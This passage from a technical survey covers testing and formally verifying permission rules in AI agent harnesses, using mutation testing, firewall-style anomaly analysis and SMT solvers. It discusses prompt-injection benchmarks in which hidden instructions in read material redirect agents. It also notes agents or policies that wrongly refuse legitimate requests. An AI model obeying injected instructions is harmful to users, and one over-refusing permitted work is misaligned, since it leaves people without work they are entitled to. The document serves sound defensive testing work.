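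For M4, the first two conditions require a git command. If the command is a push, R3 denies it with or without R4. For any other git command, the decision is "ask" either way. Nothing therefore satisfies the third condition, which proves that M4 is equivalent.

Changing the precedence order can also have no effect. Letting allow rules override ask rules changes nothing in the example, because no call matches both an ask rule and an allow rule. This supports Martin and Xie's suspicion that some of their undetected precedence mutants were equivalent. Whether a rule such as R4 is redundant depends on the whole rule set, and M4 stops being equivalent if the default changes.

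In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the solver produced a suite with a perfect mutation score for every policy, but reducing such a suite to the fewest possible tests was sometimes too resource-intensive to be practical. Tests that met modified condition/decision coverage had detected about 98% or more of planted faults in the group's 2018 experiments, but when the later study added more policies, their score fell as low as 50%. Other methods varied even more between policies, and one combinatorial method had scored anywhere from 3% to 100%. A team therefore cannot assume that a method that worked well on a published policy will work well on its own policy.

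Even when a solver achieves a perfect score, a person still has to confirm each expected result, as Shen points out for generated tests in general, because the solver derives its requests from the existing policy. The solver also uses a model of the policy language, which leaves out how a harness's code splits commands and resolves paths. Much of the difficulty in a harness lies in those steps.

Mutants can also measure how well a set of formal properties, such as "no call reads a file in `secrets`", catches faults. *Assessing Quality of Policy Properties in Verification of Access Control Policies* (Martin, Xie and Hu, 2007) uses them this way. If a faulty policy still satisfies every property, the set lacks a property that would exclude the fault.

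### Faults in the enforcing code

M1 to M10 imitate policy authors' mistakes. A software update changes the code that reads the policy file but not the file itself, so the tester needs a second group of mutants. Three examples show why this second group requires effect tests.

| Fault in the harness | Decision tests on the policy file | T1 to T8 as effect tests |
|---|---|---|
| the loader skips R1 | pass, because the tester supplies the rules | T1 and T7 fail: the agent reads the canary |
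| the read tool gets a new name | pass, because the probes use the old name | T2 fails: the permitted read no longer goes through |
| the search tool ignores read rules | pass | pass, because no probe uses the search tool |

The renamed tool can mislead a tester who uses a scripted stand-in for the model. The stand-in still calls the tool by its old name, and the harness rejects the call because no such tool exists. The canary in `secrets` stays intact, so T1 seems to pass. Only T2, the permitted neighbour, shows that something is wrong. To detect the unchecked search tool, the suite needs a copy of T1 that uses that tool.

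The source code of Codex and Gemini CLI is public, so a tester can build an altered copy with one of these faults. If the code is not available, the tester can often produce the same symptom without changing it. Deleting R1 from the loaded file without updating the suite's expectations imitates a loader that skips the rule. Misspelling the tool's name in the rule imitates the renamed tool. Connecting a harmless extra file-reading tool that is not named in any rule imitates an unchecked route. Like control runs, these experiments belong in a disposable environment.

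A mutant can also survive an effect test because another layer, such as the sandbox, still blocks the action. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji call access checks that an application contains outside its declared policy "hidden mechanisms" and propose using mutation analysis to find them. The owner should know about these checks because they may keep blocking an action after the owner deliberately removes the rule against it.

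Existing tests of ordinary tasks can supply some of the probes. *Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* describes using policy mutants to find which functional tests exercise access control, then adapting those tests to check it. A team could use the same approach to find which of its routine agent jobs depend on R5 or R6. Routine jobs are less useful for R1 to R3, because a normal job never attempts what those rules forbid.

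Developers of new enforcement systems have begun to plant faults in their own code. Zhu and Wang included "targeted security mutants" among the checks on an engine that authorises changes to an agent's plan (*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

### An experiment with ten agent workflows

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, November 2026) is the largest mutation study of agent permissions. It examined systems in which several agents share a job and hand it to one another. In one example, an airline's customer service system, a first agent passes each request to one of two specialists. One specialist answers common questions and may not call the tool that changes a passenger's seat.

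Each workflow declares its agents, their tools, the tools each agent must not use, and the permitted handovers. Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote fourteen operators that alter these declarations. Four change handovers, four change allowed tools, three change restrictions, and three change the agents or their instructions. The operators produced 1,873 altered workflows, or mutants, from ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. The researchers limited the number of mutants per operator and ran 1,084 of them, in 29,601 agent runs. They ran every test three times and counted a mutant as detected if at least two of the three runs differed from the original workflow's usual behaviour.

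The researchers judged the difference by three criteria. A coordination change is a change in the set of tools used, calls refused or handovers made. An outcome change occurs when the agent completes a task it used to decline, declines one it used to complete, or takes different steps. A safety violation is a successful call that the original workflow forbids. The table gives the mutation scores of four suites under each criterion.

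| Suite | How it selects tests | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's smoke tests | elements within two handovers of the first agent | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random | a tenth of all possible tests | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Task success | one or two tests per agent | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Full structural suite | every declared agent, tool, restriction and handover | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

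Only 177 mutants could lead to a safety violation. The smoke tests, the best of the three smaller suites, missed about 78 of them. A test of normal work catches a lifted restriction only if the agent happens to do something the restriction would have blocked, and often it does not.

Results for the three restriction operators, judged by outcome, show how much the direction of the fault matters:

| Fault | Smoke tests | Random | Task success |
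|---|---|---|---|
| an allowed tool becomes forbidden | 0.968 | 0.619 | 0.651 |
| a forbidden tool becomes allowed | 0.616 | 0.488 | 0.568 |
| the restriction disappears, but the tool is not added to the allowed ones | 0.280 | 0.190 | 0.200 |

The smoke tests catch nearly every fault that removes a permission, because some normal task then stops working. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise observed that mistakes that wrongly refuse permission are quickly detected.

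The last row is harder to interpret because the paper describes the fault inconsistently. In one place it says that the runtime offers every tool to every agent, so lifting a restriction can let a blocked call through. Elsewhere it says that the tool stays uncallable, and no mutant of this kind produced a safety violation. If the tool does stay uncallable, the low scores mean that the suites failed to detect a missing refusal rather than a forbidden action. The row for forbidden tools that become allowed is the better guide to what happens when a deny rule such as R1 stops working.

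The full structural suite scores 1.000 by construction, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant in the denominator only if some test related to the changed element detected it, and the full suite contains all of those tests. Its perfect scores therefore don't show how strong it is, and they present them as an upper bound. For ten of the 126 mutants that turned a forbidden tool into an allowed one, no test produced a forbidden call in most of its runs, so these mutants don't count against any suite under the safety criterion. Some of those restrictions may have stopped working without even the full suite detecting it.

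The full suite is also much larger than the others. It has 403 tests, while the random suite has about 40. In 248 of the full suite's tests, an agent is asked to use a tool it must not use. The comparison shows what the smaller suites miss, but not how much of the difference comes from the choice of tests and how much from their number. Comparing suites of equal size would separate the two.

Requiring two detections in three runs is too lenient for safety. Suppose an agent makes the forbidden call in 30% of runs. The probability of seeing it at least twice in three runs is

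3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

while the probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. For a deny rule, one forbidden call is enough to prove that the restriction failed. Counting single violations would raise the smaller suites' scores. It could also bring more mutants into the denominator, so the net effect is hard to predict.

All the runs used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. A more cautious model would attempt fewer forbidden calls unprompted, which would lower the smaller suites' safety scores even further, while a model that takes more initiative could raise them.

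### Faults in prompts and written policies

Some 2026 studies plant faults in the text that guides a model. Such a fault changes what the agent attempts but not the harness's rules. In the workflow study, clearing an agent's instructions was among the hardest faults to detect. The smoke tests caught 38% of these mutants by outcome, the task-success suite 32% and the random suite 27%.

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects in a simulated airline agent. The defects included a deleted policy clause, an inverted condition, a missing tool and a rule that made the agent transfer every customer to a person. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. A suite of 90 scenarios that a language model generated from the policy detected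 one of the seven defects, and a hand-written suite of 50 tasks detected none.

Averaging over the whole suite explains much of this. If *b* of a suite's *N* tests pass before the change and involve the defective element, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most *b*/*N*. The missing tool cancels reservations, and only three of the 50 hand-written tasks both needed it and had passed beforehand. Losing it could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 3/50, or 6 percentage points, which is below the threshold of 10. All three tasks failed without the tool, but random variation in the other tasks raised the total from 25 passes to 27.

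Counting only the seven tasks that involve the tool revealed the loss, a 43-point drop in the pass rate. Repeat runs made that figure less reliable, because two of the three tasks that had passed never passed again, even with the tool present. The agent without the tool failed all 21 repeat runs, but the suite was too unstable to measure the size of the loss.

The 90 generated scenarios also never tested the deleted clause, the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule, although a model had written them from the policy containing it. On the 13 hand-written tasks that involved the clause, deleting it improved the results by 31 points, because the agent had been applying it too broadly and refusing legitimate requests. A suite that rewards completed tasks can therefore score an agent higher after it loses a restriction.

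Yadav used one example of each defect and, apart from the repeats, ran each test once, so the detection counts are only a pilot result. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and does not depend on those counts. If a permission suite has 100 probes and only T4 covers R3, losing R3 lowers the pass rate by one percentage point. The tester should report each failed probe with the rule it tests, and never accept a suite because its average is high.

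*Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system in which several language models turn a written policy into formal access rules and a verifier checks the result. The paper's experiment tested the verifier by planting faults in the rules with eight mutation operators, including ones that remove a permission, add one that the text does not support, or add one that contradicts a denial. With 30 mutants per operator on each data set, it exposed a gap in the verifier that the developers had not noticed before shipping it. They repaired the verifier and reported its detection rates after the repair. Those rates are probably too favorable because the same kinds of mutants had guided the repair, but finding the gap was still useful.

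### Whether small faults stand for real ones

Mutation testing assumes that tests able to detect small artificial faults will also detect most real ones, which is known as the coupling assumption. Martin and Xie state it as a premise. Kahani and Bagherzadeh support the use of mutation scores as a guide to finding real faults by citing experiments on ordinary software by Just and colleagues and by Andrews and colleagues. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which mutants resembled real faults closely enough to be used for comparing testing methods. A correlation between mutation scores and real-fault detection can arise partly because larger test suites catch more of both kinds of fault. None of these experiments involved the permission checks of an agent harness.

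Failures already recorded in harnesses provide a direct but informal check of the test suite. T1 to T8 detect all nine non-equivalent mutants. The table shows whether they would also have detected eight of the recorded failures, assuming the tester ran the probes as effect tests on the affected version, with the example policy in the affected file.

| Recorded failure | Would T1 to T8 notice? |
|---|---|
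| Claude Code starts without managed settings it cannot parse | yes, because all the denials disappear |
| one unknown hook name disables a whole settings file | yes, for the same reason |
| a Gemini CLI command prefix ending in a space does not match | yes, through T4, if R3 has that form |
| Claude Code discards a rule with parentheses in its path | no, because `secrets` contains none |
| a deny rule misses a file reached through a symbolic link | no, because no probe uses a link |
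| a user's allow rule overrides an organisation's ask rule | no, because no probe matches both kinds |
| a hook changes a call after the permission check | no, because no probe involves a hook |
| a shell call leaves the sandbox without a prompt | no, because no probe asks to leave it |

The eight failures are a varied selection, not a random sample, so three out of eight is not an estimate of a detection rate. The probes detect when a rule stops working entirely, which is what most of M1 to M10 imitate, but they miss failures that depend on how a path is written, where a rule comes from, or what happens after the check. A perfect score on the ten mutants is therefore almost no evidence that the suite would catch failures of those kinds.

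Testers can turn each missed failure into a new operator. For example, they can plant a fault that stops the harness from following links, or one that skips the second check after a hook has changed a call, and then write a probe that detects it. Release notes and security advisories are good sources of operators because they describe real faults.

Language models can look for gaps in a test suite more directly. Kiele and colleagues gave five models short Python programs with their tests, and asked them to add a subtle fault to each program that all its tests would miss. They then used a much larger hidden set of tests to check whether each fault was real. On two collections of programming problems, 88% and 79% of the resulting mutants were real faults that the original tests missed. The figures were 12% and 23% when the models did not see the tests, and 4% and 6% for a conventional mutation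 tool.

The conventional tool was still the cheapest overall. The programs were small and had few tests, so the percentages may not hold for permission policies, but the method is easy to apply to them. A tester can give a model the six rules and T1 to T8, ask for a changed policy under which all eight probes still pass, and check the answer with decision tests. Turning R4 into an allow rule would be one correct answer.

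Running nine probes, including `git status`, as decision tests against the ten mutants and the twelve changed decisions takes 22 × 9 = 198 evaluations, which a policy engine can finish almost at once. Running them as effect tests would take 198 sessions. With a real model, each test would need 59 attempts to put a 5 percent bound on the failure rate, bringing the total to 11,682 sessions. At the average price per run in Bhardwaj's AgentAssay experiments, the 29,601 runs in the workflow study would have cost nearly $900.

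Testers can reduce the number of runs by trying fewer mutants or by running fewer tests on each one. Martin and Xie cite a study of ordinary software in which a random tenth of the mutants was only 16% less effective than the full set at measuring a test suite. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each mutant only against tests related to the element it changed, though this can miss side effects elsewhere. For a policy as small as the example, a tester can run decision tests on every policy mutant and use effect tests only for the mutants that delete a deny rule and the three faults in the enforcing code. A scripted stand-in makes the calls repeatable, so most of these effect tests need to run only once per fault.

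## Analysing the rule set with methods from firewalls

Probes and mutants test only a sample of the tool calls an agent might make. Methods developed for firewalls can check the rules against every possible call without running any of them. A firewall controls which data packets enter and leave a network, and its configuration has nearly the same form as a permission policy.

Each firewall rule pairs a pattern with an action, either accept or deny. The pattern usually covers five fields of a packet: the protocol, the source address and port, and the destination address and port. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine. The firewall checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches the packet. If none matches, a default applies. The example policy fits this form once its deny rules come first, then its ask rule, then its allow rules, with a final rule that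 asks about everything. R1 to R6 are already in that order.

### How often firewall rules are wrong

Even specialist administrators often write firewall rules that are badly wrong. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets for one vendor's firewall, collected from companies and other organisations in 2000 and 2001. It checked them for 12 kinds of error, all violations of established industry guidelines. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error. Almost 80% of the firewalls had rules that let any service in from outside and also allowed insecure access to the firewall itself.

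Wool also measured the complexity of each rule set:

complexity = rules + network objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2

Here *i* is the number of network connections on the firewall, and the last term counts the pairs of connections that traffic can pass between. A rule set of complexity *C* had about ln(*C*) + 1.5 errors, so a tenfold increase in complexity added about 2.3 errors. Every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but two others below 100 had at least six errors.

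*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) examined 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, this time from two vendors, and looked for 36 kinds of error. In 42% of the firewalls, the rules let in outside traffic to Microsoft's file-sharing services, a common route for worms. More than 60% had a rule that allowed every service to every destination. Errors again increased with complexity, which the paper measured in a new way that suited both vendors' products.

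In the first survey, newer software lowered the average from 9.63 errors to 7.17. The vendor had introduced safer default settings, but upgraded rule sets kept their old, insecure meaning, so the new defaults mostly helped people who wrote their rules from scratch. In the second survey, the software version made no significant difference for either vendor.

Both samples came from organisations that had paid for an audit, so they may overstate the problem. Wool also did not know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do, so he could count only violations of general guidelines. The percentages therefore don't apply to permission policies for agents, but the link between complexity and errors is a good reason to keep such policies short.

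### Four ways in which rules interact

Many mistakes come from how rules combine, even though each rule looks correct on its own. *Modeling and Management of Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer and Hamed, 2004) presents techniques for analysing these interactions. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) extends the work to networks with several firewalls and defines the following anomalies between rules in a single firewall.

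| Anomaly | Definition | In the example policy | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | an earlier rule with a different decision matches everything the later rule matches | none in the original order; R1 if R6 comes first | error |
| Generalisation | a later rule with a different decision matches everything the earlier rule matches, and more | R4 generalises R3; R6 generalises R1 | warning |
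| Correlation | two rules with different decisions overlap, but neither covers the other | none | warning |
| Redundancy | removing the rule changes no decision, because another rule gives the same one | R4, because of the default | error |

Generalisation is usually intentional. R6 lets the agent read everything and R1 makes an exception for `secrets`, which is shorter than listing every permitted folder. But if the two rules change places, the generalisation becomes shadowing and R1 never takes effect. This happens in Gemini CLI when somebody numbers the rules upwards in file order. R6 then shadows R1, and R4 shadows R3, so two of the policy's three deny rules have no effect.

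A correlation would arise if the owner added a rule that allows reading `**/README.md`, which matches a file of that name in any folder. This rule and R1 both match `secrets/README.md`, but each also matches files that the other does not. Claude Code would deny the read because deny rules come first. In Gemini CLI, the result depends on which rule has the higher number, and neither rule contains a reference to the other.

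R4 is redundant because the default also asks, which is why no probe could detect its deletion in the mutation test. Al-Shaer and colleagues classify redundancy in a firewall as an error because the extra rule slows filtering. Deleting R4 would be a mistake in Claude Code, though, because `git status` would then run without a prompt. A redundancy report for a permission policy is therefore valid only for a stated product and mode.

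Al-Shaer and colleagues also call a rule irrelevant if it cannot match any traffic that passes through the firewall. For example, a rule about two machines is irrelevant if the traffic between them takes another path, even if the rule looks correct. Claude Code's `Write(docs/**)` rule has the same defect, because Claude Code accepts the rule but does not use it. Finding such rules requires knowing which tools exist and which rules the harness checks for each of them.

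When the strictest decision wins, as in Claude Code and Codex, no ask or allow rule can shadow a deny rule. Searching for shadowed deny rules is therefore most useful under a priority scheme.

Even so, the order of deny rules can matter in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a deny pattern that begins with an exclamation mark removes the paths it matches from deny rules listed before it in the same source. If it is listed first, it removes nothing. It also cannot unblock part of a folder when another rule blocks the whole folder, so a public subfolder of `secrets` stays blocked under R1. An analysis that treats Claude Code's deny list as unordered would get these cases wrong.

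### Finding shadowed rules in one pass

Comparing rules in pairs misses cases where several rules together shadow another. Suppose two high-priority rules in a Gemini CLI policy allow reading `secrets/*`, which covers files directly inside the folder, and `secrets/*/**`, which covers everything in its subfolders. Neither rule shadows R1 by itself, but together they match every request that R1 would deny.

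*FIREMAN* (Yuan, Mai and colleagues, 2006) describes a tool that finds these cases. It goes through the rules once, in order of precedence, and tracks which packets the earlier rules have accepted, denied or left undecided. A rule that matches no undecided packets is dead, meaning it has no effect, and the tool compares it with the accepted and denied packets to find out why. If earlier rules have already accepted every packet that a deny rule matches, the deny rule is shadowed, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a possible serious security violation.

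For a permission policy, the same procedure needs a third set for calls that get "ask". Applied to the example with R6 at the top and R1 at the bottom, it gives these results:

| Rule, in order of precedence | Undecided calls it settles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R6, allow reading `**` | all reads | takes effect |
| R5, allow `npm test *` | all commands it matches | takes effect |
| R4, ask about `git *` | all git commands | takes effect |
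| R3, deny `git push *` | none, because R4 asks about them | shadowed |
| R2, deny editing `deploy/**` | all edits in `deploy` | takes effect |
| R1, deny reading `secrets/**` | none, because R6 allows them | shadowed |

FIREMAN stores the sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions about the bits of a packet. It checked a list of 800 rules in less than three seconds. Comparing every pair of rules in that list would require 319,600 comparisons.

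The tool also looks for packets that are blocked on one route into a network but allowed on another, which Yuan and colleagues call a cross-path inconsistency. Similarly, an agent can reach the same file through different tools. The example policy denies reading `secrets/key.txt` but allows editing it with approval. A checker that compared these routes would report the difference but could not determine whether the owner intended it.

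Yuan and colleagues obtained the configurations of three working firewalls, with 249, 94 and 36 rules. FIREMAN found violations of common security guidelines in all three. In the largest configuration, it reported eight correlations and eight generalisations, but these were probably deliberate exceptions. It also found that two final rules in that configuration resembled R4, because they denied addresses that the default denied anyway. The administrator confirmed that they were unnecessary and planned to remove them. A person reviewing a permission policy can likewise expect a few real faults among warnings about intended exceptions.

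### Asking a solver about every tool call

An owner often has a specific question, such as whether the agent can ever read a file in `secrets`. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can answer it. This is a kind of constraint solver, like the one Xu and colleagues used to find tests that expose mutants.

The first step is to write the policy as a function that takes a tool call and returns a decision. The following code does this for the example policy in the standard input language for SMT solvers. Each of the first six definitions states when a rule matches. The seventh applies the order of precedence, where `ite` means "if, then, else".

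```
(declare-const tool String)
(declare-const arg String)

(define-fun r1 () Bool (and (= tool "read")
  (str.prefixof "secrets/" arg)))
(define-fun r2 () Bool (and (= tool "edit")
  (str.prefixof "deploy/" arg)))
(define-fun r3 () Bool (and (= tool "shell")
  (or (= arg "git push") (str.prefixof "git push " arg))))
(define-fun r4 () Bool (and (= tool "shell")
  (or (= arg "git") (str.prefixof "git " arg))))
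(define-fun r5 () Bool (and (= tool "shell")
  (or (= arg "npm test") (str.prefixof "npm test " arg))))
(define-fun r6 () Bool (= tool "read"))

(define-fun decision () String
  (ite (or r1 r2 r3) "deny"
  (ite r4 "ask"
  (ite (or r5 r6) "allow" "ask"))))

(assert (= tool "read"))
(assert (str.prefixof "secrets/" arg))
(assert (not (= decision "deny")))
(check-sat)
```

The three assertions describe a violation, namely a read of a path under `secrets/` that gets any decision except deny. The solver returns `unsat`, so no such call exists. This can be checked by hand, since any call that satisfies the first two assertions makes `r1` true, so the decision is deny, which contradicts the third assertion. The result covers every file name of any length, which no finite number of probes could do.

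To model the Gemini CLI policy with R6 on top, only the definition of the decision has to change:

```
(define-fun decision () String
  (ite (or r6 r5) "allow"
  (ite r4 "ask"
  (ite (or r3 r2 r1) "deny" "ask"))))
```

Now the solver returns `sat` and can supply a counterexample that the rule set allows, such as the tool `read` with the argument `secrets/key.txt`. The counterexample can also be used directly as a probe, because it names a concrete tool call and the owner has already said that the call should be denied.

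The first query confirmed only that R1 works as written. A query based on the owner's purpose can reveal more. If the owner wants every attempt to access the secrets to be refused, the analyst removes the assertion that the tool is `read`. Even with the original rule order, the solver then finds violations, including an edit to `secrets/key.txt`, for which the policy's decision is to ask rather than refuse.

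It may also return nonsense, such as a call to a tool named `x`, because the code accepts any text as a tool's name. The analyst has to add a condition that lists the real tools. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, call such additions environment constraints. Their tool, Margrave, checked a university's policy on grades and first reported that a student could receive one grade and assign another in a single request. The policy language allowed requests with two actions, so the researchers added a constraint that every request has only one action.

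These constraints can hide real problems if they are wrong. A later version of the university's policy let relatives of teaching staff take courses. Margrave then reported that a person could both assign and receive grades. This can happen when two professors are married to each other, but an analyst could mistake it for another impossible case and exclude it. Somebody has to confirm that the system rules out each excluded case.

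### Finding out what a change to the policy does

People often change a policy without a list of formal properties to check it against. Change-impact analysis is useful in that situation because it needs only the old version and the new one. It computes every request for which the two give different decisions:

changed(*q*) is true if old(*q*) ≠ new(*q*)

Suppose a developer is tired of approving edits and adds a seventh rule to the example policy, R7, which allows editing `**`. R7 can change only the policy's decisions about edits, because it matches no other action.

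| Tool calls | Old decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| edits inside `deploy` | deny | deny |
| edits outside `deploy` | ask | allow |
| everything else | | unchanged |

R2 still protects `deploy`, since deny rules come first. But besides source code, the second row includes `secrets/key.txt`, and also the policy file itself if that file is in the project and the harness does not protect it separately. A developer who only wanted fewer prompts for `src` can see this, narrow R7 to `src/**`, and run the comparison again.

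In Gemini CLI, the result also depends on R7's priority. If the priorities run from 60 for R1 down to 10 for R6, R2 has priority 50. Giving R7 priority 70 would then make the first row a change from deny to allow.

Fisler and colleagues tried the method on the grading policy after adding teaching assistants. A careless version gave assistants the same rights as professors. Margrave listed eight changes that granted new access. Four of them involved final grades, although assistants were supposed to handle only internal grades. The mistake was visible from this list without a formal property. After a correction, all the changes involved assistants and internal grades.

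The method depends on someone reading the list. Fisler and colleagues write that a vigilant user would notice the four suspicious changes, but they did not test whether users do. Their tool can also check properties of the difference, which leaves less to read. For R7, a suitable property would be that the policy becomes no more permissive outside `src`. The owner can check this even if no one has written down what the whole policy should achieve.

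Even on a computer of the time, reading in a policy took at most 355 milliseconds, and checking each property took at most 10 milliseconds.

Later versions of Margrave added more kinds of query. *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis* (Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, 2010) applied it to firewalls, where it can also trace a decision to the rules that produced it. An example in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* compares two policies for a scientific conference. The tool returns one person for whom the policies give different decisions, an author and reviewer who is assigned to review a paper and has a conflict of interest over it.

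Change-impact analysis can also compare two versions of a harness if the analyst writes a model of each. For example, Claude Code 2.1.268 stopped applying WebFetch denials to artifacts. Comparing the same policy under the old and new matching rules would list reads of artifacts as newly permitted. If the analyst uses the same model for both versions, the comparison finds no difference.

### Larger rule sets and conditions nobody has modelled

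Real firewall languages have many more kinds of condition than the five fields, and vendors add new ones. Diekmann and colleagues addressed this problem for iptables, a widely used Linux firewall, in *Verified iptables Firewall Analysis and Verification* (2018). Their procedures convert a complicated rule set into a simple list. They proved the conversion correct using Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The procedures replace unknown conditions with approximations.

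An approximation used to check whether any forbidden call can get through should never permit less than the real policy does. The analyst should therefore assume that an allow rule with an unknown condition always applies and that a deny rule with one never does. If the analysis finds no forbidden call that gets through, that result is reliable whatever the conditions mean. If it finds one, the result may be a false alarm.

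If R1 applied only in certain permission modes, and the analyst's model left out modes, this method would treat R1 as absent, so the solver would report that the agent can read `secrets`. That might be wrong for the mode the team uses, but it would prompt somebody to check. Treating R1 as always active would produce false reassurance.

Amazon uses SMT solvers on a far larger scale. Its tool Zelkova translates its cloud customers' access policies into formulas and checks who could reach their data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes et al., 2018) describes the tool, which by then already ran many millions of times a day. Rungta's *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) reports that daily solver calls had grown from a thousand to a billion in five years. Part of the reason was that customers no longer had to write their own specifications, because Amazon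 supplies common questions, such as whether a policy gives the public access to stored files.

Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit the analysis of a permission policy with a few dozen rules. Solvers can still fail on complicated text patterns and return `unknown`, which an analyst should treat as a failed check. Harness vendors could offer ready-made questions, as Amazon does. The question "Can any rule, in any mode, allow a read under a denied path?" would be useful to nearly everyone who writes deny rules.

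### NOMOS: checking whether rules can work

Systems for agents began to include this kind of analysis in 2025 and 2026. Progent (2025) restricts tool calls by tool name and argument. It performs a simple form of change-impact analysis, using an SMT solver to classify policy updates as narrowing or widening what an agent may do. A system by Mondl and colleagues translates agents' instructions into the policy language Cedar and runs Cedar's analyser to find conflicting policies and policies with no effect.

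*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) analyses rules without a solver. It turns a company's written policy into rules that a program called a gate checks before each tool call. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes candidate rules. Each rule forbids a call either while a condition holds or until it holds, and the condition must come from a fixed list. For every condition, a table lists the arguments it examines and the tools that can change whether it holds. Most checks on the rules therefore only compare lists of names, which takes milliseconds. A majority vote among the five readings then selects the final rules.

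Yu and colleagues compiled policies for two simulated customer-service departments and counted the candidates that could not have worked properly:

| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| requires confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| examines an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
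| covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Defective candidates, out of all candidates | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

In the retail policy, a clause about authenticating customers became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. No conversation could have got past it. Users would soon notice this failure, but the third defect in the table can go unnoticed. In a second version of NOMOS, a prohibition never applies when the argument it checks is missing, so the gate allows the call.

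That version ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. On the benchmark's Slack tasks, repairing one such rule reduced the attacks that succeeded through an executed call from 15 of 105 to none. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rule was broader than the clause it came from.

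Without the gate, 66.3% of the airline agent's data-changing calls violated the policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring. The gate reduced this to 2.6%, and in retail it reduced the figure from 30.8% to 6.9%. A more permissive reading of a clause about confirmation lowers the airline agent's violation rate without the gate to 36.8%, and the improvement from 26-fold to 14-fold.

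The static checks look at one rule at a time, apart from a search for contradictory requirements on the same tool. Yu and colleagues show that this misses some conflicts, using a file of two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Both rules pass the checks, but together they permanently block both tools. FIREMAN went beyond comparing pairs of rules for a similar reason. A solver could search for such combinations, but the checks would lose the simplicity that lets NOMOS recheck a file whenever it loads.

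Another weakness is that a rule can be enforced exactly as written and still misstate the policy. NOMOS turned a clause about checking that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch such mistakes, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules against recorded sessions of an agent running without the gate. The payment rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in sessions where the agent had completed its task. Replay detects overly strict rules, since they would block actions in successful sessions. It is less likely to reveal a missing or overly narrow prohibition, which produces no refusals.

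### ActGov: deploying a policy only after a proof

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to decide whether a revised policy may be deployed. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, records of ordinary tasks, and attacks that earlier drafts failed to stop. Some rules limit each task to the tools it needs, some prohibit actions in every task, and others set conditions for doubtful cases, such as the user's approval.

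The rules do not refer to the raw text of a call. They refer to a record with a fixed set of fields, each with a limited number of values. One field, for example, gives the origin of an argument, which may be the user's request or an untrusted email. For each security requirement *A*, the solver Z3 searches for a record *r* and a decision *v* such that

*r* is a valid record, the policy gives decision *v* for *r*, and *r* and *v* violate *A*.

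If the solver finds a violation, the language model gets the counterexample and revises the rules. ActGov deploys the policy only when the solver proves that no requirement can be violated. An administrator also reviews the rules. The check works like the earlier query about `secrets`, except that it covers records instead of tool calls and a set of requirements instead of one.

The researchers tested ActGov with four language models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks. The table gives the range across the four models.

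| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, ActGov | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 3.6–11.1% | 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7% | 43.3–66.7% |
| AgentDojo | 3.1–6.9% | 0% | 65.3–87.8% | 61.2–75.5% |

Attacks seldom succeeded even without a defence, so the reductions are small in absolute terms. The effect on ordinary tasks varied. One model completed as many AgentDyn tasks with ActGov as without it, while another's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. With the policy built for AgentDojo, no attack on AgentDyn succeeded, but the second model completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks. A policy can satisfy every security requirement by refusing nearly every call, so the requirements need to be paired with calls that must succeed, as T1 is paired with T2.

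It is also unclear how much the solver contributed. Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other defences and with no defence, but not with a version of ActGov that skips the proof. The policies in the main experiments had gone through ten rounds of revision and human review, which could explain much of the result.

The proof covers the records and the rules but not the step that fills in a record. During a session, a language model fills in some of the fields by inference, such as where an argument came from. If it marks an attacker's address as coming from the user, the gate can allow the call even though the policy is provably correct. ActGov also assumes that every action passes its check before reaching the outside world, which is the principle Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

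### Where tool calls differ from packets

A firewall can base its decision on a few fields of fixed size. With IPv4 addresses, the five usual fields total 104 bits, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. That is too many to test individually, but the set is finite, and an analysis can divide it up exactly. FIREMAN is therefore guaranteed to find every misconfiguration of the kinds it defines, without false alarms.

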